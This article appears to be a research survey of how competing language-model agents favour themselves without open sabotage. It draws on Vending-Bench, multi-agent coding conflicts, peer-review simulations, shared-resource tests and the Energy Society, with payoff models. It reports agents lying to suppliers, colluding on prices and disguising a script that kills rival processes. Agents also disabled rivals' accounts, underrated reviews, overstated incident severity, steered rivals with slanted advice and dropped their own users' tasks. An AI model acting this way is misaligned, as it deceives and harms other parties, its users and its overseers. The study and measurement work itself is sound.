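# Self-serving behaviour without overt sabotage among competing language-model agents

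## What counts as self-serving behaviour between competing agents

A language-model agent competing with others is self-serving when it shifts an outcome in its own favour, at the expense of its rivals or the task they share, through choices that also have an innocent explanation. It may give a rival slanted advice, withhold help, overstate the quality of its own work, score a competitor low or propose rules under which it will probably win. A careless or merely opinionated agent could do the same, so this behaviour is harder to identify than sabotage.

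A language model produces text, and it becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve certain goals, and names memory, planning and tool use among the parts that turn a static model into one. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, writes out a next step (send an email, change a price, edit a file), sees the result and repeats. Many models also write some reasoning before they act. Other agents do not see this reasoning, but researchers often can, and much of the evidence about what agents are trying to do comes from it.

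Agents can share an environment in different ways. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent manages a vending-machine business. Futurism reported that in the simulation's Arena mode, rival agents run machines at the same location and fall into price wars. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which dozens of the company's Claude models worked on one software project. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models argue against one another under a prompt that stresses competition. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulate a scientific conference where every agent is both an author and a reviewer, so each one grades papers that compete with its own for a limited number of places. To help the Australian government prepare for agents interacting outside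 the laboratory, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for agents deployed across organisational boundaries.

A setting is competitive when the agents have separate goals and one agent's gain can reduce another's. It can be competitive without anyone intending it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to move the same Python program to a different language. Only one could succeed, and none of them knew at the start that the others existed.

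### Absolute and relative payoffs

An agent gains when its rivals do worse if its payoff is relative, as in a ranking or a contest with one winner. An absolute payoff depends only on what the agent itself earns.

Suppose agents A and B sell drinks in the same building. A earns 100 a week and B earns 120. A has time for one more action this week. It can improve its own stock, which brings in 10 more, or disrupt B's deliveries, which costs A 5 and B 30.

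| A's action | A earns | B earns | A's absolute payoff | A's lead over B | A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve its own stock | 110 | 120 | 110 | −10 | second |
| Disrupt B's deliveries | 95 | 90 | 95 | +5 | first |

With an absolute payoff A should improve its stock, since disruption leaves it 15 worse off. With a relative payoff it should disrupt, and the 5 it spends on doing so buys it first place. (Real cases also turn on what else the agent could do with its turn, and on the risk of getting caught.)

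Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses an absolute payoff, the agent's own money balance at the end of a simulated year. Agents with absolute payoffs can still compete. If two of them sell to the same customers, a price cut by one takes sales from the other. Competition is less obvious at the conference, where each author counts its own acceptances. But only the top 27% of papers get in, so if a rival's paper loses its place, another paper takes it.

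Purely relative rewards may become common in training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* considers agents that share a task but are each rewarded according to how much they seem to have contributed. He expects free-riding, deceptive claims of credit, and agents that obscure their contributions so that others cannot steal them. He reports no experiment that tests this forecast.

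### Five kinds of conduct

The main test for classifying what competing agents do to each other is whether the act has an ordinary reason, other than favouring the agent or hurting a rival. An ordinary reason is one that an agent with no stake in beating anybody could also act on. The reason must be true of the act, not just something the agent could say afterwards.

In fair competition, the ordinary reason for an act fully explains it. When a rival's machine ran out of Kit Kats in the Arena, Claude raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. This was fair to the rival, although the article treats it as the conduct of a robber baron and customers might agree. Sellers ordinarily charge more for scarce goods, and the price increase did the rival no harm beyond what it had already suffered by running out.

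Self-serving behaviour also has an ordinary, true reason, but that reason would have supported other choices equally well, and the agent took the one that suited it. The three agents with the Python program are an example. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents proposed to settle their dispute with a performance contest between the languages. A measurable criterion is a sensible way to end a quarrel, but that does not explain why the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral and would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, that agent called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", which describes the category well.

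Other runs of the same experiment went worse and produced hidden harm, in which an agent damages a rival and disguises what it is doing. One agent, running on Opus 4.8, wrote a script that killed its competitors' processes in a loop and gave it an innocuous name so that it would pass for a system health monitor. The name suggests an ordinary reason for the script, but anyone who reads the code can see that the reason is false.

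Overt sabotage can be recognised from the act itself, because its only plausible purpose is to damage a rival or its work. For example, Anthropic's agents disabled each other's user accounts on the shared machine. An agent may still have a justification. One copy of Mythos Preview, which could revoke its rivals' access, weighed the harm to "real colleagues" against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable. But locking a rival out does nothing for the program except stop the rival from working on it, and the agents could have asked a human to decide.

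Open defection occurs in games whose rules include an explicitly selfish option. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than if both cooperate. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version in which they could talk. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Defection here has no ordinary reason behind it and needs none, because the option is part of the game and everyone knows what it means.

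The test also separates acts that researchers sometimes group together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains a scenario in which two programs share a limited allowance of requests to an online service. The predicted risky behaviour is that the agent drains the allowance with many simultaneous requests or kills the other program, then tells its monitor that aggressive data collection was essential. This prediction is part of the scenario, not an observed result. Draining the allowance is self-serving because an agent that wants data quickly has a reason to send many requests, whereas killing the other program collects no data.

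Li and colleagues call it "sabotage" when a reviewer reports a score two levels below its honest one, which on their scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 turns an 8 into a 5. By the test above, this is underrating, a form of self-serving behaviour. A low score nearly always has a possible ordinary explanation, because honest reviewers disagree a great deal. When the NeurIPS conference gave papers to a second, independent committee in 2021, 23% of the decisions changed. The experimenters know the honest score and can fairly call the gap deliberate, but conference organisers see only the reported 5.

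An agent can't pass off self-serving judgments as honest differences of opinion when anyone can check the work. Another scenario in the *Behavioural Framework* has an agent judge the output of two programs, one of them 100% accurate. The feared behaviour, which counts as hidden harm, is that the agent repeatedly rejects the accurate program's output, with elaborate excuses, until the system shuts that program down.

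### Whether instructed self-interest is misconduct

In many experiments, researchers tell the agent to look after itself. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in their competitive condition the goal of maximising its own energy, the budget that kept it running. This raises the question of whether such an agent does anything wrong when it favours itself.

One view is that a self-serving agent has followed its instructions. Somebody chose its goal, and a seller that passes up business to spare a competitor serves its owner badly. The competitor has its own agent to look after it. In markets and courtrooms, each side presses its case, and the procedure is supposed to produce a tolerable result without much restraint from the parties. People in business also bluff and withhold information every day, so a stricter standard for software needs an argument.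 And a simulation has no victims. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 making this last point in its reasoning, where it said it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

The opposing answer starts from the fact that instructions leave much unsaid. Anthropic's example, "buy me new shoes", mentions no size, budget or deadline, yet any reasonable person would know that the speaker has all three in mind and cares about things besides shoes. An instruction to make money leaves out just as much. The person giving it presumably does not want the agent to lie in their name, wreck a project that others depend on or expose them to a lawsuit. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the later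 Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while it fabricated supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. A real owner would stop benefiting from that balance once the supplier or the customers found out.

The two sides disagree less about the goal than about what it permits, and the most useful question is who can waive which duty. An owner can tell an agent not to help competitors, because the owner never owed them help, but cannot excuse it from telling suppliers the truth, because that duty is owed to the suppliers. A reviewer has even less latitude because it acts for the conference, and an author's wish to get in does not permit it to mark rivals down. The instruction is therefore a good defence for setting a price, choosing a product or staying silent towards an agent that is only a competitor, but a poor one for making a false statement or giving a dishonest score. Slanted advice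 falls in between, because the adviser may say nothing untrue, but offering advice implies that it is meant to help the recipient.

An agent that yields to its rivals can also fail its own user. When the Rust agent won the performance contest, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase. Anthropic points out that they abandoned their own users' requests under a deal the agents had made among themselves. In other runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which seems the better way to respect everyone's interests.

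Borderline cases remain unsettled, so "self-serving" works best as a description that doesn't judge the behaviour. It also matters how much of the behaviour the experimenter asked for. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, the models hardly appeared competitive without the explicit competition prompt, and showed only a little puffery (exaggerated claims about their own work that nobody can check). Competitive behaviour under such a prompt therefore partly reflects obedience to it.

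### Behaviour and motive

The five kinds of conduct describe what an agent does and what reasons for doing it were present in the situation. They don't explain why the agent actually did it, and the same act can have very different causes.

Sometimes an agent's recorded reasoning is plainly calculating. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, the agent received a proposal to coordinate prices and wondered whether anyone would report it for collusion. It concluded that the rules did not forbid coordination, agreed, and raised its core beverage prices by about 34%.

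Behaviour that looks self-serving sometimes involves no plan against other agents. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Any single agent would have appeared to be trying to take the whole queue, but every agent had made the same bad decision and nearly all of them ended up worse off. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes even less strategic behaviour. In one condition, the agents came to use less text and give less accurate answers. The paper attributes this to selection acting on the whole population, and no individual agent had set out to exploit the rules.

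Training can also produce self-serving habits. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced Claude's lies, cartels and unpaid refunds in the Arena to training in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents, and that the company left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, so Anderson's report that the behaviours disappeared is too strong. The training evidently explains much of the conduct, but not all of it.

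Private reasoning helps to tell these origins apart, but it is not a reliable account of an agent's motives. Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, and later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid for contracts and revise their strategies after each round. The agents drifted towards deception even where honest bidding could still succeed, increasingly excused what they were doing, and in some cases came to deny that they were being dishonest. An agent like that could deceive its rivals and leave behind reasoning that seems innocent.

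Motive matters most when somebody tries to stop the behaviour, because changing the incentives should work if an agent is acting strategically but may do little if it is acting out of habit. Li and colleagues tested something close to this. They placed some reviewers in rings whose members shared the goal of getting each other's papers accepted, and these reviewers underrated outsiders far more often than reviewers without a ring did. The researchers then told ring members to count only their own papers. Members running on a DeepSeek model still underrated outsiders in 39% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For a Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 15%. A simple numerical agent that only maximised its own expected acceptances showed no such gap. Removing the shared goal reduced the original gap by a little over half in the DeepSeek agents and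 by less than a third in the Qwen agents.

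## When sabotage pays and when quieter self-interest does

Changing the incentives affects an agent only to the extent that it responds to them, so it helps to know what a purely strategic agent would do. Such an agent sabotages a rival only when it gains more from the damage than it loses by carrying out the act and giving up other uses of its turn. In many competitive settings this condition is hard to meet, because an agent gains more by doing its own work. The condition is much easier to meet for slanted advice or an ungenerous score, because an agent can give either as part of a task it has to do anyway.

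### The payoff condition

Suppose n agents compete, and agent i earns e_i. An agent with an absolute payoff cares about e_i alone. To cover relative payoffs as well, subtract some share of what the rivals earn:

value to agent i = e_i − λ × (average earnings of its n − 1 rivals)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the rivals' success counts against the agent. At λ = 0, the agent's payoff depends only on its own score. At λ = 1, it depends only on the agent's lead over the average rival, so lowering that average by one point raises the payoff as much as earning a point.

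Now let the agent sabotage one rival. The act has a direct price, c. It also has an opportunity cost, w, which is what the agent would have earned by spending the turn on work. The rival loses D, but the average over all rivals falls by only D/(n − 1), so the damage is worth λD/(n − 1) to the saboteur. Sabotage sometimes brings the saboteur a direct gain as well, g. Locking a rival out of a shared machine, for example, frees the machine. Putting these together, sabotage pays only if

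g + λD/(n − 1) > c + w

When an agent's payoff is absolute, sabotage can be worthwhile only if it brings the agent a direct gain. Under a relative payoff, the damage to the victim also counts, but it counts less as the number of rivals grows. The saboteur alone bears the burden of the act, while every other rival also gains ground on the victim, so each has a reason to leave the sabotage to someone else.

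The inequality leaves out retaliation by the victim and penalties from a supervisor. An agent that expects either should add the expected loss to the right-hand side.

### A worked example

The point values here come from the Energy Society, the experiment in which Hansen and colleagues had agents earn the energy that kept them running. Each of the five agents takes one action a day. A medium job earns 500 points, so if an agent solves such a job half the time, a day's work earns 250 points on average. Sabotaging a job uses 10 points and the day's action, and it makes the job worthless to anyone who attempts it. For now, this example leaves out what the agents spend on generating text.

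The saboteur gives up 10 + 250 = 260 points. If it guesses correctly which job a rival will attempt, that rival loses 250 on average. With λ = 0 and no direct gain, the saboteur gets nothing in return. With λ = 1, the damage is worth 250/4, or about 62, which is far less than 260. The saboteur still loses more than it gains if all four rivals have picked the sabotaged job. Agents who solve the same job split its reward, so the four rivals lose about 469 points between them, and their average falls by 117.

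| Situation (no direct gain) | Value of the damage | Cost of the act | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, five agents | 0 | 260 | No |
| λ = 1, five agents | 62.5 | 260 | No |
| λ = 1, two agents | 250 | 260 | No, narrowly |
| λ = 1, five agents, saboteur has no job worth attempting | 62.5 | 10 | Yes |

Most of what an agent loses by sabotaging is the day's work it gives up. An agent with nothing useful to do should therefore sabotage even if it cares only a little about its standing (any λ above 0.16). In the Energy Society, an agent loses 10 points whether it sabotages or does nothing, so an idle agent gives up effectively nothing by sabotaging. Agents there chose sabotage only four times, all from one model, which was among those that had spent more energy than they earned in the basic version of the experiment. This is consistent with the prediction, but four choices are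 too few to support a conclusion.

Each day in the Energy Society begins with a discussion in which every agent recommends an action to every other. At the experiment's rates, writing 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) uses about 3 of the smallest models' points, whether the advice is slanted or honest. Giving slanted advice also doesn't use up the agent's turn. Both terms on the right-hand side are therefore close to zero, so any gain is enough to make slanted advice worthwhile.

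Suppose agents A and B are both considering the same medium job. If both attempt it, each can expect 187.5 points, because they split the reward when both succeed. If B goes elsewhere, A can expect the full 250. So A recommends that B take an easy job instead, which is worth 200 points and which B solves four times in five. If B agrees, it can expect 160 points, 27.5 fewer than if it had stayed, while A gains 62.5. Even if B takes such advice only one time in ten, A gains about 6 points per message on average. A can also truthfully point out that putting two agents on one job is wasteful. A has reason to send this message even when λ = 0, meaning that it cares only about its own points and not about beating anyone.

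### Where the weight on rank comes from

The designer of the reward usually sets λ, knowingly or not. But a language model might also give weight to its standing when nobody rewards it for doing so. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for this by having each choose between pairs of payoffs for itself and a peer. In one example, GPT-5-mini took 4 points and gave its peer 2 instead of taking 5 and giving its peer 7, because the larger payoff would have left it "worse off comparatively". With two agents, that choice makes sense only if λ is above 0.2. A preference for equality can't explain it, since the scores differ by 2 points either way.

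The models behaved differently. Qwen-3-30B began cooperatively, then gave up 4 points to lower its opponent's score after seeing an aggressive move. Llama-4-Maverick accepted losses to penalise its peer, while Grok-3-mini mostly pursued its own points. But the evidence that these are settled preferences is weak. The researchers presented the game as a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, which suggests that rank matters. They also interpreted the choices inconsistently. When Mistral-Small reliably picked option B in one version of the game, they called it cooperative and fair, but they took the same choice by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a sign of competitive positioning. Still, the study makes it plausible that λ can be nonzero even when the reward formula leaves rivals out.

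### The economics of tournaments

Economists worked out the argument for human employees decades earlier. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argued that when workers' rewards depend on comparison with one another, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. Some narrowing is therefore efficient within the group whose members compete, even though it also weakens the incentive to work. This gives a reason for personnel managers' common claim that more equal pay reduces conflict among workers, although the better workers may resent it.

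Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, built a small, testable version of this. Three employees compete for a winner's prize, and the two losers each receive a smaller one. The gap between the prizes is Δ. Each employee chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s. An employee's output is its own effort, minus the sabotage by the other two, plus a random number drawn uniformly from −60 to 60. Effort costs e²/70 and sabotage costs s²/20. Sabotage costs more than the same amount of effort because a saboteur is assumed to need extra work to hide it.

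In equilibrium, one more unit of either activity raises the chance of winning by 1/120 and is therefore worth Δ/120. A selfish employee adds effort until the next unit costs that much, and does the same with sabotage:

2e/70 = Δ/120, so e = 7Δ/24

2s/20 = Δ/120, so s = Δ/12

With a prize gap of 120, each employee puts in 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each employee loses 10 units of output to each of two colleagues, which leaves 15 of the original 35. Doubling the gap doubles both effort and sabotage.

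These employees sabotage each other whenever the prizes differ at all, whereas in the worked example sabotage was not worthwhile even at λ = 1. The results differ because the employees can sabotage without stopping work. The first unit of sabotage loses them a twentieth of a point and, with a prize gap of 120, gains them a whole point. Much of what Harbring and Irlenbusch call sabotage is also quieter than open destruction. Their examples include refusing to cooperate, concealing information and passing on misleading information, as well as destroying a colleague's tools.

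In the tournament, 336 students played 30 rounds for money in groups of one employer and three employees. Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap. When the employer raised total wages but left the gap alone, employees worked harder but sabotaged no less, which makes sense because less sabotage would have hurt their own chances. The basic instructions avoided loaded words and only asked employees to choose two numbers. When the researchers called one of those numbers "sabotage", employees chose less of it, although the payoffs were identical. Letting everyone exchange messages also reduced sabotage, because groups agreed on smaller prize gaps and higher output.

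Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer, since saboteurs hide what they do. Harbring and Irlenbusch cite a 1998 questionnaire by Drago and Garvey in which workers reported that people in their groups helped each other less where promotion incentives were strong. They also cite an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which people could influence how their competitors' work was measured. Participants expected their rivals to do this, so they put in less effort from the start. Sabotage can therefore reduce output both through the damage it does and by discouraging people who expect it.

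### A test with two agents and a shared system

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied language-model agents that would benefit from acting against a rival. In the main environment, two agents running on the same model shared a pool of machines, and each had to get a software release through automated tests before a deadline in round 12. Each had a written assignment that covered only its own release, but its technical permissions also let it cancel or restart the other's. Nobody told the agents to interfere, and with perfect play an agent could finish by round 9 or 10 without doing so.

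The reward for agent i, whose own score is S_i and whose rival's score is S_j, was

R_i = (1 − λ)S_i + λ(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2)

At λ = 0 the agent's reward is its own score, and at λ = 1 it depends only on the difference between its score and the rival's. Cancelling the rival's release lowers the rival's score from 100 to 0, which adds 50λ to the agent's reward. The damage falls on a single rival rather than being spread over a group, and cancelling takes only one command.

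According to Kanchi, agents come under pressure to interfere when they have a relative objective, can see that they are losing, and have a means of acting on the rival. To find out what makes an agent use that means, Kanchi varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the list of possible actions shown to the agent included the one against the rival, and whether the agent also saw what that action would achieve. The tool for acting on the rival was available throughout. Three models played 52 episodes under each of the eight combinations. The table gives the number of episodes in which an agent changed the state of its rival's release.

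| Reward | Action against the rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No single factor raised the rate on its own. A competitive reward made no difference unless the list included the action. Under an independent reward, listing the action made no difference unless the agent was also told its effect. Combining a competitive reward with listing the action clearly raised the rate in Sonnet 4.5, but the smaller increases in the other two models could be chance. Also stating the action's effect raised the rate further in all three models.

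The competitive rows are what the payoff condition would lead one to expect. The top row is not. In half of the cases behind it the reward was competitive, the tool was there and interfering was just as profitable, yet no agent did it. The inequality describes when sabotage would pay a perfectly attentive agent, and these agents evidently did not search their toolbox for ways to hurt a rival. An experiment that finds no sabotage may only have failed to put the option in front of them. (GLM-5's zeros in that row are less informative, because it returned no text in about a third of its calls. In an earlier trial in another environment it did interfere once in ten episodes without a listing.)

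The nine episodes under an independent reward need another explanation, since agents there got no reward for hurting the rival. Restarting the rival's release also makes it lose its place in the queue for machines, so an agent might have hoped for a direct gain. But in 6 of the 13 acts of interference under an independent reward, the agent reasoned about the reward formula or its relative standing, so some agents may have been competing even though they weren't rewarded for it.

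The effect of starting behind is the least tested part of the account. One agent started behind in every combination, so the experiment cannot show how agents behave when they are level or ahead. Starting behind probably matters, because an agent that will miss its deadline anyway gives up little by using a turn against its rival. No agent that started behind finished its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes. Kanchi therefore doesn't claim that these agents passed up a workable honest route, although a simulation of perfect play shows that one existed.

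In a second environment, two analysts each had a security incident to resolve and needed the same escalation slot, which only one could hold at a time. In 43 of 44 acts of interference, the interfering agent could not get the slot at that moment. By interfering, it stood to gain the slot, which is g in the payoff condition. In the software environment, the incentive was instead relative standing. Agents reasoned about the reward formula or their standing in 88% of the 396 acts, and in about half they wrote out the calculation. One calculation gave the agent a reward of 100, which assumes that it would finish its own release.

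The models also differed in ways that their payoffs don't explain. In the incident queue, with the action listed and its effect stated, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine episodes out of ten. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 episodes across both environments. Some of those episodes offered little temptation, and zero interference in ten episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Still, the contrast in the tempting condition is large. Sonnet 5.5 noticed the "tempting shortcut" and turned it down because it "would harm the other participant". Most refusals were based on harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the resource was outside the agent's assignment. Opus 5.5 showed signs of knowing that it was in a test, so its restraint is harder to interpret. Lazear allowed for a similar difference among people when he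 distinguished "hawks" from "doves", who find sabotage harder.

Kanchi then revised the incident queue so that both analysts could meet their deadlines if they behaved properly. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek in 24, and the rival missed a deadline it could have met in 15 and 14 of those episodes, respectively. A simple program that refused any action on the other analyst's incident stopped the interference entirely, and both agents then finished in every episode. A second language model acting as gatekeeper did almost as well.

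Neither safeguard could stop an agent from overstating the severity of its own incident, which pushes the rival out of the slot. This counts as self-serving behaviour rather than overt sabotage because analysts often raise severity levels for good reasons. Kanchi could identify it only because each simulated incident had a correct level. With the safeguards in place, agents overstated severity five times, once causing the rival to miss its deadline. Five cases are too few to show whether blocking overt sabotage led agents to overstate severity instead. The agents also had little to gain from doing so, since both could finish honestly.

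### Why agents defect in labelled games

Recent models almost always take an openly selfish option when a game offers one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that set individual gain against the common good, with instructions to maximise their own points. When they played a game only once, five of the six consistently chose the selfish action, most often 100% of the time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Earlier studies had linked defection to models that reason at length before answering, but here a Gemini model defected even with its reasoning switched off.

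The prisoner's dilemma in this study shows why the result is consistent with sabotage being rare elsewhere. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 extra point whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's score by 2. Since a player has to make some move, defecting uses no extra turn, and it carries no fee. The direct gain is 1 and the cost is 0, so the condition holds with λ = 0. When the researchers had another model sort the players' stated reasons, most were about the player's own payoff and very few were about competitiveness.

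Repeating the game can make defection less rewarding, because a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Two players who always cooperate can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points each. A player who defects against someone who responds by defecting in every later round gets 3 points at once and can expect 4 more from mutual defection, for a total of 7. Even a wholly selfish agent should therefore cooperate if it expects that response.

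On a scale from 0 (the payoff from universal defection) to 1 (the payoff from universal cooperation), the agents averaged 0.07 in the single games and 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly. They did better still when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew (0.70) or sign contracts that moved points between players (0.80). Reputation worked poorly, with an average of 0.32 when partners changed every round and agents could see a new partner's record, and 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each approach can, in theory, support full cooperation, but their proof doesn't rule out everyone continuing to defect.

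Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found cooperation over several rounds in games with a range of possible moves. In one, agents bid for shares of a limited resource. In the other, a Cournot game, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as the total rises. Take two sellers who each earn their quantity times (15 − total quantity). If each responds selfishly to the other, both produce 5 units and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75 units, each earns about 28. Starting from 5, one agent cut its output in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. (Their customers would call this a cartel.)

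How the researchers framed the task mattered a great deal. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round alone settled on the selfish outcome. When agents in both games had a goal covering several rounds but no further advice, they changed their moves slowly and cautiously, and where they ended up depended on where they had started. The published prompt for cooperative play, from the resource game, gives much more guidance. It explains that lower bids would benefit everyone, recommends a low bid as a signal, and tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. The cooperation that followed shows that agents can carry out such a strategy, but it is weaker evidence that they would arrive at one unaided.

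Yao and colleagues describe the agents' choices with a formula that adds some of the other players' earnings to each agent's own, which amounts to a negative λ. The weight on others' earnings grew as the agents made concessions to each other, collapsed when the researchers had the opponent overproduce, and recovered when the opponent made amends. It also shrank as the last round approached, and in that round the agent made its most profitable selfish move. Cooperation failed when agents could see only the total of everyone's choices, and it broke down abruptly when one seller's advantage became large. The researchers derived the formula from the agents' own reasoning and choices, so it summarises the behaviour without independently testing it.

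### What keeps sabotage rare

A labelled game and the Energy Society differ mostly in what an agent gives up and gains by harming another. A defector in the game gains directly from a move it had to make anyway, whereas a saboteur in the Energy Society gives up a day's work for damage that brings it no energy. The same reasoning applies to several other settings. A reviewer in the peer-review game must submit a score in any case, so a low one takes no extra turn. In Anthropic's migration conflict, only one agent could succeed, and shutting out a rival cleared the way for the agent's own version, so the direct gain was large and open sabotage followed.

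Losing a day's work may not fully explain why agents avoid sabotage. Students sabotaged less when the researchers used the word "sabotage", and Sonnet 5.5 turned down an attack that would have benefited it. Hansen and colleagues describe their destructive action as sabotage, and language models may avoid an action with that name regardless of what they give up to take it. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because sabotage always used up the day's action. Letting agents sabotage a job and still work that day would separate them, provided the reward also gave them something to gain from a rival's loss.

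## Advice that steers rivals

An agent that has to advise its rivals can steer them away from the work it wants without saying anything false. In the Energy Society, agents earn the energy that keeps them running and have the chance to give such advice. One version also gives them the option to sabotage. Hansen and colleagues concluded that competing agents rarely sabotaged one another but did use advice selfishly. The claim about advice is plausible, but the main evidence is that competing agents recommended wasteful job assignments more often than cooperating agents did, and careless planning could produce the same difference.

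### How the Energy Society works

Each run has five agents and lasts 30 simulated days. The agents use small open models, which anyone can download: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The number before the final B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Every day the simulation offers 12 jobs: four easy ones worth 200 energy points each, four medium ones worth 500 and four hard ones worth 800. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions from 13 subjects, and their difficulty is based on how often strong models answer them correctly. A wrong answer earns nothing. When several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward equally.

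Agents pay for everything they write, including their reasoning. Each time an agent calls its model, the cost is

C = k × T × S^α

where T is the number of tokens written, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, k = 0.015 and α = 0.5. The cost per token therefore grows with the square root of the model's size, so the 9-billion-parameter model pays one and a half times as much per token as a 4-billion-parameter model. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting until another agent donates some.

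The day begins with a discussion, in which each agent recommends one action to every agent, including itself, and gives a short reason. All active agents see all the recommendations, but no agent has to follow them. In the decision phase, each agent chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing (which costs 10 points). The agents choose without seeing one another's choices and cannot change their own afterwards. In the action phase, those that picked a job see the possible answers for the first time and select one.

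Each agent has a record of its own last ten days and every other agent's last five. These records cover actions, results and donations, but not advice, so an agent that gives a rival bad advice doesn't get a reputation for it.

The researchers compared two objectives. In the competitive condition, they told each agent, "Your goal is to maximize your own energy." In the cooperative condition, the goal was to maximise the agents' combined energy. Besides the baseline, they ran versions without the extra cost for larger models, without the discussion, without memory, with only six jobs a day and with a sabotage option. They ran each version under both objectives with the same five random seeds, which kept the sequence of jobs the same.

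No agent donated in the competitive baseline, but the smaller ones did under the cooperative objective, so the agents evidently understood whose energy they were supposed to maximise. In the baseline, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days in every run, while Qwen3-8B lasted 14 days on average and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 5. Under the cooperative objective, these two lasted 19 and 10 days because the smaller agents kept reviving them. Gemma spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

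### Four acts of sabotage

All four acts of sabotage came from Qwen3-8B in the competitive condition. They made up 8% of its actions, which implies about 50 actions across the five runs. In the competitive baseline, the model did nothing on 10% of its turns, so it may have sabotaged on days when it would otherwise have been idle.

Hansen and colleagues interpret the low number as reluctance to give up a chance to earn energy. But sabotage earned these agents nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have harmed a rival for their own gain.

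In another simulation, described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), agents could gain resources by killing rivals. These agents also used up energy and died when it reached zero, and they could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack. Several models, including GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, killed other agents for their resources, and attack rates exceeded 80% when resources were extremely scarce. The models and the simulated world both differed from those in the earlier simulation, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the payoff. It does suggest that a count of only four acts of sabotage is poor evidence of a general aversion to harming rivals.

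### What the agents advised

To look for less obvious selfishness, the researchers analysed the recommendations in all the versions that had a discussion. They used four measures.

| Measure | What counts | Competitive condition, compared with cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended collisions | An agent assigns the same job to several others but not to itself | More frequent |
| Requests for donations | An agent recommends that another agent donate to it | Agents made requests in both conditions |
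| Following one's own advice | An agent does what it recommended to itself | Slightly more often |
| Following others' advice | An agent departs from its own recommendation and does something that at least one other agent recommended to it | No consistent difference |

The main evidence of self-serving advice comes from cases where an agent advises two rivals to take the same job. Agents that succeed at the same job split the reward, so this advice usually wastes some of the rivals' effort. The adviser avoids this waste because it hasn't assigned itself to that job.

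Hansen and colleagues point out that asking for donations is selfish in the competitive condition, because the energy would benefit only the agent that asks. In the cooperative condition, an agent might reasonably ask for energy to earn more for the group. But even a selfish request is hardly devious, since every agent can see who is asking and who would benefit. No agent in the competitive baseline ever gave any energy away.

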